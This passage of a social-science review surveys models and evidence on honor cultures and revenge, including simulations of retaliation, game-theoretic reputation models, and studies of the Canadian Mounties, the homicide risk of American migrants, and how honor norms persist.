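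Honor agents survived where the police were ineffective, even in very tough environments. Once the police were effective more than half the time, honor agents nearly vanished, even in mild environments, and so did aggressive agents. Rational and interest agents replaced both. No agent in this simulation owns livestock, so weak enforcement and a few aggressors are enough to sustain retaliation without herding. That agrees with the finding that kin vengeance is also common among farmers and foragers.

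Honor and aggressive agents thrived under the same conditions, but at different times. In a run where the police were effective 5 percent of the time, aggressive agents formed clusters and spread. Small groups of honor agents then appeared at the edges of these clusters and took them over. Once the aggressive agents were almost gone, rational agents replaced most of the honor agents, which allowed aggression to return. The researchers compare this cycle to that of fox and rabbit populations, with honor agents as the foxes.

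The honor agents decline after their victory because their reputation benefits them only while there is somebody to deter, yet they still fight battles they will probably lose and sometimes start fights themselves. A rational agent in a peaceful neighborhood avoids those losses. Retaliation in this model therefore tends to remove, over time, the conditions that favor it. The honor agents' reputations last only as long as the agents do, but human communities also pass on stories and teach their children, which could slow the decline.

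When Nowak and colleagues removed honor agents from the model, only aggressive agents survived under weak authorities. When they kept honor agents but froze every reputation at its starting value, honor agents almost disappeared and aggressive agents again took over. Fighting back succeeds in this model because the reputation it builds prevents later attacks, giving honor agents time to recover their strength.

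### What the simulation takes for granted

The simulation's strongest assumption is that an agent who calls the police loses more reputation than one who surrenders, even if the police arrive and punish the attacker. This reasonably describes an honor culture, since Pitt-Rivers reported much the same view of lawsuits in Andalusia. But the stigma of calling the police is part of what the simulation is supposed to explain, because a man who reports a thief in a dignity culture does not become a laughingstock.

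If reputation in Nowak and colleagues' model means only a reputation for fighting, it is reasonable to assume that calling the police does not earn one. But the model leaves out another kind of reputation, because attackers look for targets who seem weak and never learn to avoid a target who always calls an effective police force. If they could learn this, interest agents would suffer fewer attacks, and honor agents might lose their advantage even when the police were effective much less than half the time. The 50 percent threshold is therefore a property of this simulation, not an estimate of how good real police must be.

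The name "rational" is also misleading, because a rational agent in the simulation compares its strength with its opponent's but ignores how a surrender will affect its reputation. A rational bluffer would sometimes fight a stronger opponent because the fight could prevent later attacks. The simulation's results show that always fighting back can beat shortsighted surrender, but they cannot show that it beats bluffing, because no agent in the simulation bluffs this way.

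Nowak and colleagues varied many of the parameters and the structure of the network, and the main results held. They also found that people have less confidence in the police and the courts in countries whose constitutions refer to honor more often. This fits the model, though constitutional language is an indirect measure of how people respond to an insult.

*Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that includes the missing foresight. Each agent's resources change over time, and it suffers badly if they drop below a "desperation threshold." In each period an agent can steal, submit, or adopt a violent strategy, which means fighting anyone who tries to steal from it. Agents calculate which option will serve them best over many later periods, given what everyone else is doing. Thieves compare several possible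 victims and prefer submissive ones.

Agents below the threshold generally steal because they have little left to lose. Those above it become violent when theft is common, and poor agents just above it do so most readily, since one theft could push them under. Violence is also the best choice when hardly anyone else is violent, because thieves can always find an easier target and a violent agent rarely has to fight. It becomes attractive again when nearly everyone is violent, because thieves then concentrate on the few who submit. At intermediate levels of poverty, a population can end up either fairly peaceful or entirely violent under the same conditions, depending on how it started.

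These agents value reputation because it deters future thefts, as a bluffer would. But an agent gets a reputation for toughness just by choosing the violent strategy for that period, even if it has never fought, and it cannot change its mind once the thief arrives. De Courson and colleagues call this a simplification. It removes the raided herder's problem of whether to carry out a threat that has already failed to deter. The model explains why people would want to be seen as violent when theft is common, but it assumes that others believe them.

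### Why cowards help avengers

Nowak and Cohen also worked on *The Importance of Being Unearnest* (Hernandez, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), which combined retaliation with cooperation. Cohen had found in earlier work that the two go together in honor cultures. In a laboratory study, the Latino and white Southern participants who most strongly endorsed honor violence also walked the farthest to repay a favor. Participants from other backgrounds showed no such relationship, or the opposite one.

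The simulation has four types of agent. Strong Reciprocators cooperate and punish anyone who cheats them. Trusters cooperate but never punish. Exploitive Egoists cheat others and retaliate if anyone objects. Opportunists cheat when they can, never fight, and offer just enough cooperation to avoid punishment.

If two cooperative agents meet, both gain. A Truster that meets an Opportunist loses its investment, while a Strong Reciprocator gets at least partial cooperation because the threat of retaliation deters the Opportunist. A Strong Reciprocator that meets an Exploitive Egoist enters a feud that harms both over several rounds.

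Suppose, for illustration, that full cooperation gains an agent 10, being cheated loses it 10, and Opportunists offer partners they fear half of full cooperation. In a population without cheats, Strong Reciprocators and Trusters both average 10, so a readiness to punish makes no difference. If half the population are Opportunists, Strong Reciprocators average 7.5 and Trusters average 0. If Exploitive Egoists replace the Opportunists, Trusters still average 0, but Strong Reciprocators can average less than 0 because of the feuds.

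A readiness to retaliate helps most against people who back down. Hernandez and colleagues found, in simulations and in an experiment with human participants, that Opportunists allow Strong Reciprocators to grow in number, even though the two behave in opposite ways. In Nowak and colleagues' model, by contrast, honor agents flourished by defeating aggressors. If Hernandez and colleagues are right, an honor culture depends more on timid cheats than on dangerous enemies.

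Hernandez and colleagues also found that very strict demands for cooperation, backed by severe punishments, can reduce voluntary cooperation. Opportunists can tolerate such demands because they cooperate just enough to escape punishment, and they displace people who would have cooperated without any threat. A community may therefore become more obedient but less helpful. Hernandez and colleagues connect this result with the low levels of volunteering and trust in many societies with strict norms.

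The Opportunists in this model seem able to tell whom they must appease. If they mistook Strong Reciprocators for Trusters, they would cheat them, and the Reciprocators would have to punish the cheating at some loss to themselves. As in McElreath's model, the advantage of retaliation depends on how well people know one another.

### Revenge as proof of good character

In Otto's 2026 model, nearly everyone is normal, but a few people are amoral and always cheat. Where people hold honor beliefs, they expect a decent person to retaliate when cheated, so they assume that anyone who lets the matter go is one of the amoral few. They also expect that person never to punish anyone, which invites more cheating. Otto's model reverses the reputation game that Kreps and Wilson analyzed, in which a few people are unusually tough and everyone else imitates them.

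Two strangers play the game. One can trust the other by offering a reward r for honesty. If the other is honest, the person who trusted gets 1 − r. If the other cheats, the cheat gets 1 and the victim loses 1. The victim can then spend p on revenge, which takes P away from the cheat. News of the cheating reaches a share g of the population. Players multiply each later payoff by β for every period they wait, so a β close to 1 means they are patient.

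The reward has to be large enough to make honesty worthwhile. Honest people receive r in every period, which is worth r/(1 − β) altogether. Cheats receive 1 − P once, and afterwards only the share 1 − g of people who have not heard about it will deal with them. Setting the two values equal gives the smallest reward that works when moral rules apply to everyone, which Otto calls generalized morality:

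r* = (1 − P)(1 − β) / (1 − β(1 − g)).

Gossip, patience and the threat of revenge all reduce this reward. Otto then derives the most that a victim would be willing to spend on revenge in order to keep honor intact:

p* ≤ β[(1 − r*)(1 − P) − r*] / [(1 − β)(1 − P)].

Suppose revenge takes 0.2 from a cheat and news reaches 30 percent of people. If β is 0.9, the necessary reward is about 0.22, and victims will spend up to about 4.6 on revenge. If β is 0.5, the necessary reward rises to about 0.62 and the limit on spending is negative, so victims will not retaliate. With these values of P and g, revenge is possible only when β is above about 0.73.

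The same formulas show how much gossip matters.

| Patience (β) | Share who hear (g) | Reward needed (r*) | Most a victim would spend on revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.62 | None |

The bound of 4.6 is surprisingly high, because the victim lost only 1 and the revenge takes only 0.2 from the cheat. A quarrel over very little could therefore be worth serious harm to the person who pursues it. The actual amount, up to this ceiling, depends on what people in a given society regard as sufficient. Otto also notes that when people differ in how much they lose by taking revenge, a higher ceiling means that more of them can meet the norm.

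The ceiling on what people would give up for revenge depends on how badly they do after losing their honor. If they could still make deals by offering the higher reward needed without a threat of revenge, about 0.27 in the 4.6 example, keeping their honor would save them only about 0.05 per deal, and they would give up about 0.5 for revenge instead of 4.6. People would give up a lot for revenge to keep their honor only if losing it shut them out of good deals, as happens to a Pashtun who breaks the tribal code and faces ostracism.

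Under dignity beliefs, people infer nothing about a victim's character if the victim doesn't take revenge, so victims have no reason to retaliate. Honor beliefs and dignity beliefs are both self-sustaining. The model can explain why honor beliefs last and how they affect behavior, but not why one society has them and another doesn't.

Otto's logic also leaves little room for forgiveness. A victim may privately think the cheat made an honest mistake, but still has to punish the offense to avoid looking amoral. With dignity beliefs, the victim could accept an apology and keep dealing with that person.

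### Otto's tests of the model

Otto read 2,552 paragraphs of ethnography about revenge and other sanctions to test these predictions on 128 mostly preindustrial societies. A society counted as relying on revenge if avengers ran a risk or made a real sacrifice, others approved, and people used revenge against many kinds of offense, not just murder or adultery.

Societies with honor beliefs one standard deviation stronger were 18 to 20 percentage points more likely to rely on revenge. Those with a similarly greater concern for the future were 20 to 23 points more likely to do so, and those where people relied more on give-and-take between partners were 20 to 24 points less likely. Otto controlled for specialized judges, population density and the strength of kinship ties, and in some analyses for terrain, climate and political complexity.

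The result for honor is less convincing because Otto's measure of honor beliefs partly overlaps with the outcome. It compares how often folklore involves revenge, aggression and anger with how often it involves forgiveness and mercy, and people who practice revenge are likely to tell stories about it. The results for patience and reciprocity don't have this problem.

Otto found the same pattern in 272 present-day regions, most with 5 to 15 million inhabitants, using surveys from 2002 to 2022. The measures of patience, reciprocity and willingness to punish unfairness came from the Global Preferences Survey, which Cao and colleagues had also used. Patience and punishment could appear related because some respondents rate themselves highly on everything, but that would not explain why, as the model predicts, regions with more reciprocity have less punishment. Still, both datasets show only correlations,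 and a society in which revenge keeps the peace may also give people more reason to plan ahead.

In the model, gossip supports revenge by making honor worth more, but a strong threat of revenge leaves less need for gossip. Among the 128 societies, those that punished offenders through their reputations were 14 to 20 percentage points more likely to also rely on revenge, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in only one of five analyses. This is weak support for the idea that revenge needs an informed audience.

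### Violence that only some can afford

Thrasher and Handfield treat revenge as a matter of reputation, but they also describe a different way in which honor violence can inform other people. Suppose that people of high and low quality both want to attract partners, and that partners can't tell them apart. A costly act can identify the high-quality people if its cost c lies between what each type gains from acceptance:

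benefit to the low type < c < benefit to the high type.

If acceptance is worth 10 to high-quality people and 4 to low-quality people, an act that reduces the performer's payoff by 6 can distinguish them, because high-quality people gain 4 overall by performing it and low-quality people would lose 2. If acceptance were worth 10 and 9, the reduction would have to be between 9 and 10, and people would find it much harder to settle on an act that worked.

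Thrasher and Handfield apply this to European dueling, using a model by Douglas Allen and Clyde Reed. Gentlemen in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries usually had courts to protect their property, so they did not need a reputation for revenge as herders did. But political patronage depended on trust. Those with good connections had the most to gain from being accepted, so only they would find it worthwhile to risk death in a duel. The same may be true of Southern planters.

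Thrasher and Handfield offer a similar explanation for honor killings. A family whose daughter has broken sexual norms may lose marriage prospects for its other children. The family punishes her severely to convince others that it expects no more scandals, since a family that expected more would gain less from the punishment. Thrasher and Handfield admit that some families hide a daughter's conduct instead, and that nobody knows how often families in these societies punish so severely.

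The two explanations predict different patterns of violence. To keep a reputation for revenge, a man must answer each new offense, because the next challenger will be watching. In a feud, one act of revenge puts the other family's honor in question, so the families take turns. Thrasher and Handfield argue that this is why feuds last a long time without necessarily growing into wars. If violence is instead a costly signal, one duel may be enough to show that a man belongs among gentlemen.

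Norms can strengthen either motive. Relatives all benefit when one of them defends the family, but the defender takes most of the risk, so each would prefer to leave it to someone else. A metanorm of punishing shirkers solves this problem and makes the family more dangerous to attack. The family's reputation then gives it another reason to keep the norm. Thrasher and Handfield suggest that this feedback explains why honor codes are rigid, though they do not include it in their equations.

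### Genes, norms or learned responses

It is often unclear what the spread of a strategy in a simulation represents in a human population. In Nowak and colleagues' model, new agents copy a neighbor's strategy, which could represent children inheriting a temperament, children learning a code, or young men imitating someone successful. In *Which evolutionary model best explains the culture of honour?*, Linquist argues that researchers should separate such possibilities because they lead to different predictions.

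Norms of honor may spread because people readily pass them on, whether or not the norms help anyone survive. If so, they could be as common among farmers as among herders, and could last even where they do harm. Alternatively, humans may have an inherited capacity to defend their reputations, which becomes more aggressive where a bad reputation leads to losses. If so, people should become touchier soon after they take up herding, without first developing and teaching a code.

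Linquist also considers two combinations of genes and culture. In dual inheritance, a small number of norms interact with inherited dispositions. In cultural niche construction, many norms and practices support one another, so removing any one changes little. Linquist compares this to military training, in which dropping a single routine would not make soldiers disobedient.

Linquist compared these explanations using descriptions of herding and horticultural societies from a large ethnographic database. Aggressive responses to insult were more common among the herders, which counts against the idea that honor norms spread regardless of how people live. Linquist favors niche construction, but partly on theoretical grounds, and presents the comparison as a pilot study. To separate the explanations properly, researchers would need to study societies that share most of an honor code but lack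 one part of it, such as telling boys to hit back at bullies.

The models differ in whether and how individuals adjust to their surroundings. De Courson and colleagues' agents share a basic decision rule and respond to their circumstances, which is close to the idea of an inherited capacity that adjusts to local conditions. In Otto's model, shared beliefs differ between societies, and individuals respond sensibly to the beliefs they find. Nowak and colleagues' agents can't adjust, so their population changes only as agents die and newcomers copy another agent.

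Linquist also draws on the economist Robert Frank, who proposed in 1988 that uncontrollable anger can make threats credible. People who recognize this temperament in someone, perhaps from his reaction to a minor insult, will avoid provoking him. Frank's argument could explain why committed types exist, provided that calm people can't easily fake a temper.

### Do the models produce committed types or bluffers?

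One way to classify the avengers in these models is to ask what they would do if nobody could ever find out.

| Model | How retaliation spreads | Would the avenger retaliate unseen? |
|---|---|---|
| McElreath | Successful strategies become more common | Yes, because the strategy responds only to the opponent's record |
| Nowak and colleagues | Agents die and newcomers copy a contact | Yes, honor agents always fight back |
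| Hernandez and colleagues | Successful types reproduce | Yes, Strong Reciprocators have a fixed disposition |
| de Courson and colleagues | Agents choose what serves them best over time | Yes within a period, but they would not choose violence if it brought no reputation |
| Otto | Normal people protect their honor | No |
| Thrasher and Handfield, on revenge | Ordinary people imitate a few tough ones | Only the tough ones would |

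The models in which strategies reproduce all produce types committed to retaliation, but none includes bluffers who could have replaced them. The models in which people look ahead produce bluffers or something close to them. These results therefore do not show that selection favors commitment over bluffing. Testing that would require a model in which both types compete in the same population, with some offenses committed in public and some in private.

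Bluffers have an advantage in such a contest because they avoid pointless reprisals, but they have to judge correctly whether anyone will find out about an offense. Suppose that one offense in five stays secret, a reprisal sets the avenger back 5 points, and letting a public offense pass sets him back 50 through later attacks. Over five offenses, a bluffer who is always right about secrecy finishes 5 points ahead of a committed type. But each time he mistakes a public offense for a secret one, he loses a net 45 points. If he makes this mistake for more than about 3 percent of public offenses, the committed type does better.

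This calculation assumes that observers can't tell bluffers from committed retaliators except by what they do. If they can, as Frank and also Friedman and Singh suppose, raiders will pick on bluffers whenever there are no witnesses, which gives commitment a further advantage. A bluffer does better if he can easily tell who is watching. Where gossip travels through people he has never met, he will often be wrong about what others know, and always hitting back may serve him better than careful judgment.

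## How long honor norms outlast their causes: evidence from 1998 to 2025

A good police force should soon stop rational bluffers from taking revenge, but committed types would carry on. Social scientists say a norm persists when it outlasts the conditions that favored it. To demonstrate persistence, they need people who live under the same conditions now but whose families or home towns once lived under different ones, and such people are hard to find.

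In Otto's model, a man who cares only about his own payoffs keeps taking revenge for as long as his neighbors would think badly of him for stopping. So even if honor norms clearly outlast their causes, that would not prove that avengers are committed types, who retaliate whatever the payoff.

### Mounties on the Canadian Prairies

The psychologist Steven Pinker suggested that Canada is more peaceful than the United States partly because the Mounties, its federal mounted police, reached the West before the settlers did, so the settlers did not need a code of honor. Restrepo (2015) tested this idea within Canada in *The Mounties, Hockey Violence, and the Origins of Peace*. He compared places in Alberta, Saskatchewan and Manitoba by their distance from the early Mountie forts, and found that places farther away were more violent both during settlement, from about 1890 to 1920, and long afterwards.

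There are no homicide statistics for the settlement period, so the evidence is indirect. Restrepo writes in *Canada's History of Violence* (The New York Times, 2015) that settlements far from the forts had more widows than widowers in the 1911 census, which suggests that unusually many men had died. He thinks homicide is the most likely reason but says that nobody knows for certain. Accidents in logging, railway building and farming also kill more men than women, and such work may have been more common in remote places.

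By 2014, police had covered the whole region for generations. Yet communities that had been at least 62 miles from a fort during settlement had 45 percent more homicides per person and 55 percent more violent crime than communities that had been closer to one, after adjusting for population and urbanization.

The strength of this evidence about policing depends on why the Mounties built their forts where they did. They built them before the settlers came, so the settlers' violence cannot have determined the locations, but the locations were not random either. The government sent the force west to suppress whisky traders, who had built stockades on some of the rivers, and to bring Indigenous peoples under control before farmers arrived. If the forts went to the most troubled places, the areas around them should have been more violent than average, and Restrepo's comparison would understate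 the benefit of policing.

The way fort sites were chosen could exaggerate the forts' benefit. A garrison needs water, supplies and a passable route, and places with these also attract railways, merchants and prosperous farmers. Calgary, for example, began as a Mountie fort. Distance from a fort may partly reflect isolation and poverty, which can raise the homicide rate without any code of honor. The government also planned to settle groups it considered reliable, mainly English-speaking Protestants of northern European descent. If these groups got the land near the forts, differences between settlers could be mistaken for an effect of the police. Any comparison for 2014 must also account for remote Indigenous communities, for whom the Mounties' arrival meant dispossession as much as protection.

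Distance is also an imperfect measure of how much policing a settlement received. The Mounties set up patrol routes after the North-West Rebellion of 1885 so that officers would circulate more widely, according to an article by Jeffrey Monaghan summarized in the Osgoode Society's *Monaghan on Mounties and the Myths of Settler Colonial Policing* (2014). A farm 80 miles from a fort might therefore have seen a patrol regularly. Random measurement errors like this usually make a real effect look smaller.

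### Hockey players from places without police

Restrepo removed many of the differences between places by comparing 737 hockey players from the Prairies who played in the National Hockey League between 1980 and 2007. Players born in areas that had been beyond the Mounties' reach averaged about 1.4 penalty minutes per game, and the others averaged about 1. The difference held between players on the same team and in the same position, after he allowed for experience, age, height and weight. It amounts to one more two-minute penalty every five games, or about 100 more minutes over a career.

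A player's hometown could affect his penalty minutes through the role teams choose him for, even though a poor local economy or a distant police station cannot directly affect what he does on the ice years later. Teams have long employed "enforcers," whose main job is to fight, and a boy from a remote town with little coaching may have had a better chance of reaching the league as an enforcer than as a scorer. Comparing players in the same position would not remove this difference, since most enforcers and most scorers are forwards. Penalty minutes also include tripping and other fouls that have nothing to do with retaliation.

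The penalties also can't show whether a player is committed to retaliating or only bluffing. A hockey player performs in front of thousands of people and will meet the same opponents again, so even a bluffer would have good reason to hit back. However, Restrepo reports that players often rely less on the norms of their home region as they gain experience, which suggests that the habit can weaken even in men who grew up with it.

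Restrepo also found that early policing displaced violent norms that immigrants had brought with them, so a group's violent past mattered less if the state was firmly in control when the group arrived. This agrees with Grosjean's finding that Scots-Irish settlement predicted later homicide only where institutions were weak. Early policing also seems to have had more effect on newcomers than later policing had on communities where a violent code was already established.

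Income inequality may also explain the contrast between Canada and the United States. Daly, Wilson and Vasdev (2001) found that local inequality appeared sufficient to account for the difference between the two countries' homicide rates. Poor places are often unequal too, which makes the effects of inequality and low average income hard to separate, but in Canada the richer provinces were more unequal, and inequality still predicted homicide. This weakens the national comparison that Pinker began with more than it weakens Restrepo's study, because inequality would explain Restrepo's results only if it were also greater in places far from the old forts.

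### What migrants carry with them

Migrants offer a better test than places do, because people from peaceful and violent states often move to the same county. Larsen and colleagues used American death certificates, which recorded the victim's state of birth in 1959–61 and again from 1979. They combined these with census counts to calculate the rate of homicide deaths among, for example, people aged 25 to 29 who were born in Kentucky and lived in Ohio. They compared this with the white homicide rate in the birth state in 1933–42, the first decade with death certificates from nearly the whole country. The study covers only white migrants, because most Black Americans historically lived in a small number of states, many of them violent.

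Kentucky had the highest white homicide rate in the 1930s. By 1959–61, about 1.4 million Kentuckians had moved to Ohio and Indiana, where they died by homicide almost three times as often as the locals (5.3 per 100,000, compared with 1.8). Northeasterners who had moved to the South also had a relatively low rate, at 2.8, compared with 5.9 for Southern-born people who had moved to another Southern state and 1.6 for Northeasterners who stayed at home.

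Larsen and colleagues measure persistence by comparing migrants with people who stayed in their birth state. In 1959–61, a 1 percent higher historical homicide rate in the birth state was associated with a 0.96 percent higher rate among those who stayed and a 0.60 percent higher rate among those who left. The study divides the second figure by the first to get 62 percent persistence. For 2000–17, the corresponding figures were 0.69 and 0.37 percent, which give 54 percent persistence.

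These percentages are easy to misread. They do not mean that 62 percent of migrants kept an honor code, or that 62 percent of a migrant's risk came from home. Suppose one state had twice the historical homicide rate of another. In 1959–61, the people who stayed in the more violent state would have had a homicide rate about 95 percent higher than the people who stayed in the safer one. Among people who had left these two states, the gap would have been about 52 percent. (These conversions are approximate, because the researchers added 1 to each rate before taking logarithms.)

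Part of the migrants' gap reflects who moves and where they go. Larsen and colleagues therefore compared migrants of the same age group living in the same state, which lowered estimated persistence to 50 percent in 1959–61 and 31 percent in 2000–17. They also compared migrants within counties, such as Texans and New Yorkers who both lived in Los Angeles County, and controlled for age, sex and the size of the migrant group. The table shows the association for migrants, the association for people who stayed, and the first as a percentage of the second.

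| Comparison | 1959–61 | 1979–91 | 2000–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.60 / 0.96 (62%) | 0.44 / 0.86 (51%) | 0.37 / 0.69 (54%) |
| Same age group and state of residence | 0.47 / 0.94 (50%) | 0.34 / 0.85 (40%) | 0.21 / 0.67 (31%) |
| Same county, with controls | 0.39 / 0.80 (49%) | 0.35 / 1.02 (34%) | 0.18 / 0.61 (30%) |

The county results make it unlikely that people from violent states were simply moving to violent parts of the country. They could still have moved to more dangerous neighborhoods within a county, which death certificates would not show. Easier access to guns is also unlikely to explain the pattern, because the researchers found considerable persistence for killings both with and without guns.

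The association appears among men and women, married and unmarried people, and most age groups, but it is much weaker among well-educated migrants. In the state-level data for 2000–17, it was 0.20 for the quarter of migrant groups with the least schooling and 0.04 for the quarter with the most, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the county data, the figures were 0.20 and 0.08. Education might weaken the norm, or it might move people into jobs and neighborhoods where quarrels seldom turn deadly.

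### Why larger groups might keep a norm

Persistence also depended on how many migrants from the same state lived in a place. In 1959–61 the association was 0.46 for migrant groups of above-median size and 0.03 for smaller ones. In 2000–17 the figures were 0.24 and 0.09. This is what we would expect if a norm needs other people to enforce it. A lone Kentuckian in an Ohio town has no other Kentuckians around to despise him for walking away from an insult.

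But small groups could produce a weak association even if their members were just as attached to the norm. A group with 1,000 person-years of data and a true homicide rate of 5 per 100,000 has only a 5 percent chance of recording a homicide. Most such groups will therefore show a rate of zero, whether their members come from a safe state or a violent one, and taking logarithms shrinks the few very high rates. Larsen and colleagues argue that noise should stop mattering once groups are large enough, whereas persistence seems to keep rising with group size. They still call the result suggestive at best. Modeling the number of deaths instead of the logarithm of the rate would allow a better comparison of large and small groups.

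### Victims, not killers

All of these figures are for homicide victims, not killers. Larsen and colleagues would have preferred to study killers but had no reliable data on them. They argue that dying by homicide and committing it are closely related because most homicides grow out of personal conflicts, in which the same man may be the attacker one day and the victim the next.

This is plausible for young men who fight in bars, but less so for others in the data. In 2000–17, migrants aged 75 and over from historically violent states also had a higher risk. So did married women. The researchers suggest that some men respond violently to real or imagined infidelity because they see it as an insult. If a woman from Kentucky marries a man from Kentucky, her risk may reflect his norms rather than hers. Migrants may also be in more danger because they spend time with others from the same state.

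People from honor cultures die by homicide more often, even though a reputation for revenge is supposed to protect its owner. Larsen and colleagues propose that habits which kept people safe in dangerous states put them at risk in safer ones. The threshold for profitable retaliation helps explain how. When a man moves to Ohio, the share of potential offenders who know his record, q, falls to nearly zero. If he keeps retaliating, he takes the same risks as before but deters hardly anyone.

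The birth state's homicide rate may also reflect some other feature of the state. Historical income, unemployment and dependence on farming predicted migrants' risk in 1959–61 but lost most of their predictive power later. The nonwhite share of the population remained a significant predictor through 2000–17. Larsen and colleagues connect this with the Deep South, where state institutions were weak and the economy exploited much of the population. They say they cannot isolate the cause and describe the evidence for a culture of honor as suggestive.

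### What migrants believe

Larsen and colleagues looked for the norm itself by surveying 7,494 white Americans, 3,312 of whom had left the state where they grew up. They registered their predictions before the final survey of 4,078 people in September 2023, but the published estimates also include 3,416 people from earlier pilot surveys. The results were similar in both samples.

People from historically violent states were more likely to agree that a "real man" never backs down from a fight, and more likely to rely on family rather than the police when somebody harmed a relative. Other questions described provocations, such as a stranger pouring a drink over a man's head in a bar, and asked how respondents, their friends and a typical person from home would react. For some of the estimates, the table shows the difference, on a scale from 0 to 100, associated with coming from a state with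 twice the historical homicide rate.

| Belief or habit | People who stayed | Migrants |
|---|---|---|
| A real man does not back down | 6 | 8 |
| Trusts family over the police | 5 | 5 |
| Typical person from home would respond aggressively | 6 | 7 |
| Friends from home would respond aggressively | 8 | 6 |
| Would respond aggressively oneself | 7 | 4 (not significant) |
| Owns a gun mainly for protection | 19 | 8 |
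| Thinks the local police are ineffective | 4 | 1 (not significant) |
| Describes oneself as hotheaded | 3 | 1 (not significant) |

The researchers acknowledge that the differences are modest, though they were more than twice as large among rural respondents. Migrants seem to have kept their ideas about manhood but adjusted their opinion of the police to fit where they now live. If so, learning that the police are competent is not enough to change how a man thinks he should respond to an insult.

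Larsen and colleagues included a few questions about rival explanations and found no consistent support for them. Low living standards and contempt for the law were not related to the historical homicide rate. But respondents from violent states were clearly less likely to have grown up with both parents, so family disruption remains a possible explanation for some of the results. That would be hard to reconcile with Cohen's account, in which intact families help sustain the norm.

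*Observing the Southern US Culture of Honor Using Large-Scale Social Media Analysis* (2024) looks for the norm in social media and reports that internet users from regions where honor matters more are more likely to show traits that the theory predicts. Like a survey, this method can show how people express themselves but not whether they would retaliate.

### Families and close communities

The most obvious way for a norm to outlast its cause is for parents to teach it to their children. The migrant data are consistent with this, but they cannot separate teaching from experience. People from violent states also reported seeing more violence growing up, so they may have learned the norm from that violence rather than from their parents. Comparing children born in Ohio to Kentuckian parents with the children of their Ohioan neighbors would help separate the two. Death certificates identify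 where the victims were born, but Larsen and colleagues did not trace the victims' parents, so the study cannot show whether the norm reached a second generation after the move.

Cohen argued that close communities help families preserve the norm. His county comparison found that, in the South and West, stable counties had more argument-related homicides than unstable ones (22.8 against 18.3 per 100,000 young white men) but fewer homicides committed during other felonies (4.6 against 8.8). Neighbors who know one another apparently discourage robbery but not fighting over an insult, and may even encourage such fights. Cohen cites a similar finding by Christopher Ellison that Southerners who went to church more often were more likely to approve of defensive or retaliatory violence, while churchgoers in the country as a whole were less likely to.

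The evidence that stable communities restrain such violence in the North is weaker. Once Cohen controlled for poverty, population and race, stability was associated with slightly more of these killings in the North too, although the relationship was about seven times as strong in the South and West. Rivera, Chu and Loftin's reanalysis and the Appalachian study also cast doubt on the pattern, so it is weak support for a theory of persistence.

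Cohen's theory explains how disorder could create a norm that then persists in stable communities. Once families and churches had adopted the frontier's code, the same stability that reduced ordinary crime kept the code in place. The code should weaken when migration or economic change breaks up those communities. Cohen proposed testing this by tracking homicide, approval of violence and community stability in the same places over a long period. His own data covered only a few years, so they could not show that stable communities had slowed any decline in the code.

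### Mistaken beliefs about other men

A norm can also survive because people think it has more support than it does. Ten friends might each think no less of a man for ignoring an insult, yet believe that the other nine would despise him. All ten would then fight when insulted, and every fight would strengthen the others' mistaken belief. None of them is a committed type, and the norm could collapse if they talked about it honestly.

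Vandello, Cohen and Ransom (2008), in *U.S. Southern and Northern Differences In Perceptions of Norms about Aggression*, looked for such mistakes in the South. In one study, Southern men who witnessed a conflict were more likely than Northern men to think that other people were encouraging aggression. They concluded that such perceptions could sustain the norm apart from any regional difference in personal values.

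Men outside the South also misjudge their peers. Vandello, Ransom and colleagues, in *Men's Misperceptions About the Acceptability and Attractiveness of Aggression*, found that men in general overestimated how aggressive their peers were, how much those peers approved of aggression, and how attractive women found it. Women did not make the same mistakes about their own peers. If men everywhere overestimate the demand for toughness, this can explain regional differences only if Southerners overestimate it more, or if the same error has worse consequences where people already expect fights.

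The migrant survey fits this explanation fairly well. Migrants from violent states expected other people from home to respond more aggressively, and said they would do so themselves, but the link with home-state violence was about twice as strong for what they expected of others. This gap could also arise if respondents described their old neighbors accurately but made themselves sound more peaceful than they are. Researchers could test the first explanation directly by telling Southern men what their peers really think and seeing whether the men become more willing to walk away.

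Politeness may make quarrels more dangerous. In *When You Call Me That, Smile!*, Cohen, Vandello and colleagues (1999) found that Southerners were slower than Northerners to notice signs of hostility as a dangerous situation developed. Where people hide their irritation to avoid giving offense, others get little warning before a quarrel turns violent. The danger of sudden violence gives everyone another reason to be polite. Friendly and helpful cities also had different patterns of argument-related violence in the North and the South, which fits this explanation but is only indirect evidence of the cycle.

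### Laws that suit the norm

People who value self-protection may vote for laws that make it easier, and those laws can keep the norm useful. Restrepo argues that a violent culture fosters political views and institutions that suit it, and reports that Canadians in areas once beyond the Mounties' reach are the most likely to vote for the Conservatives, who oppose gun restrictions. In the United States, the employers and newspapers that treated honor killers leniently in Nisbett and Cohen's field experiments could also help sustain the norm.

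Cohen examined whether more stable Southern and Western states also had politicians and laws more tolerant of violence. He scored members of Congress from 0 to 1 by how often they supported gun control. The average was 0.16 in the more stable Southern and Western states and 0.37 in the less stable ones, a difference just short of statistical significance. In the North, politicians from stable states supported gun control somewhat more than those from unstable states.

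Other results fit less well. The strictness of state gun laws hardly differed between stable and unstable states in the South and West. Self-defense law is the area most closely connected with retaliation, but community stability affected it no more in one region than in the other. Cohen suggests that self-defense law is too obscure to attract much political attention. Another possible explanation is that lawmakers follow broad regional opinion and close communities have little influence on the laws.

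Permissive laws are also poor evidence of how a norm survives unless they change what people do. To test whether they do, researchers would have to compare violence before and after a legal change in places with similar norms. Cohen's comparison shows only that the laws and the norm often occur together.

### Present incentives

Martin Daly and Margo Wilson doubted that the survival of attitudes explains much of what others call cultural inertia. In an early paper, *Homicide and cultural evolution*, they complained that theories of cultural transmission treat a person as "a passive vessel rather than an active strategist." They wanted to know what people gain from violence now, and they applied this approach to the South in a 2010 chapter, *Cultural inertia, economic incentives, and the persistence of "southern violence"*.

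In their 2003 talk *Why are homicide rates so variable between times and places*, Daly and Wilson argue that children are "skeptical revisionists" who form their values partly by watching how society actually works. A boy whose father tells him to fight over insults will notice whether men who do so end up respected or in prison. On this view, attitudes that no longer help people should disappear fairly quickly, and if one survives, researchers should look for something in present conditions that still rewards it.

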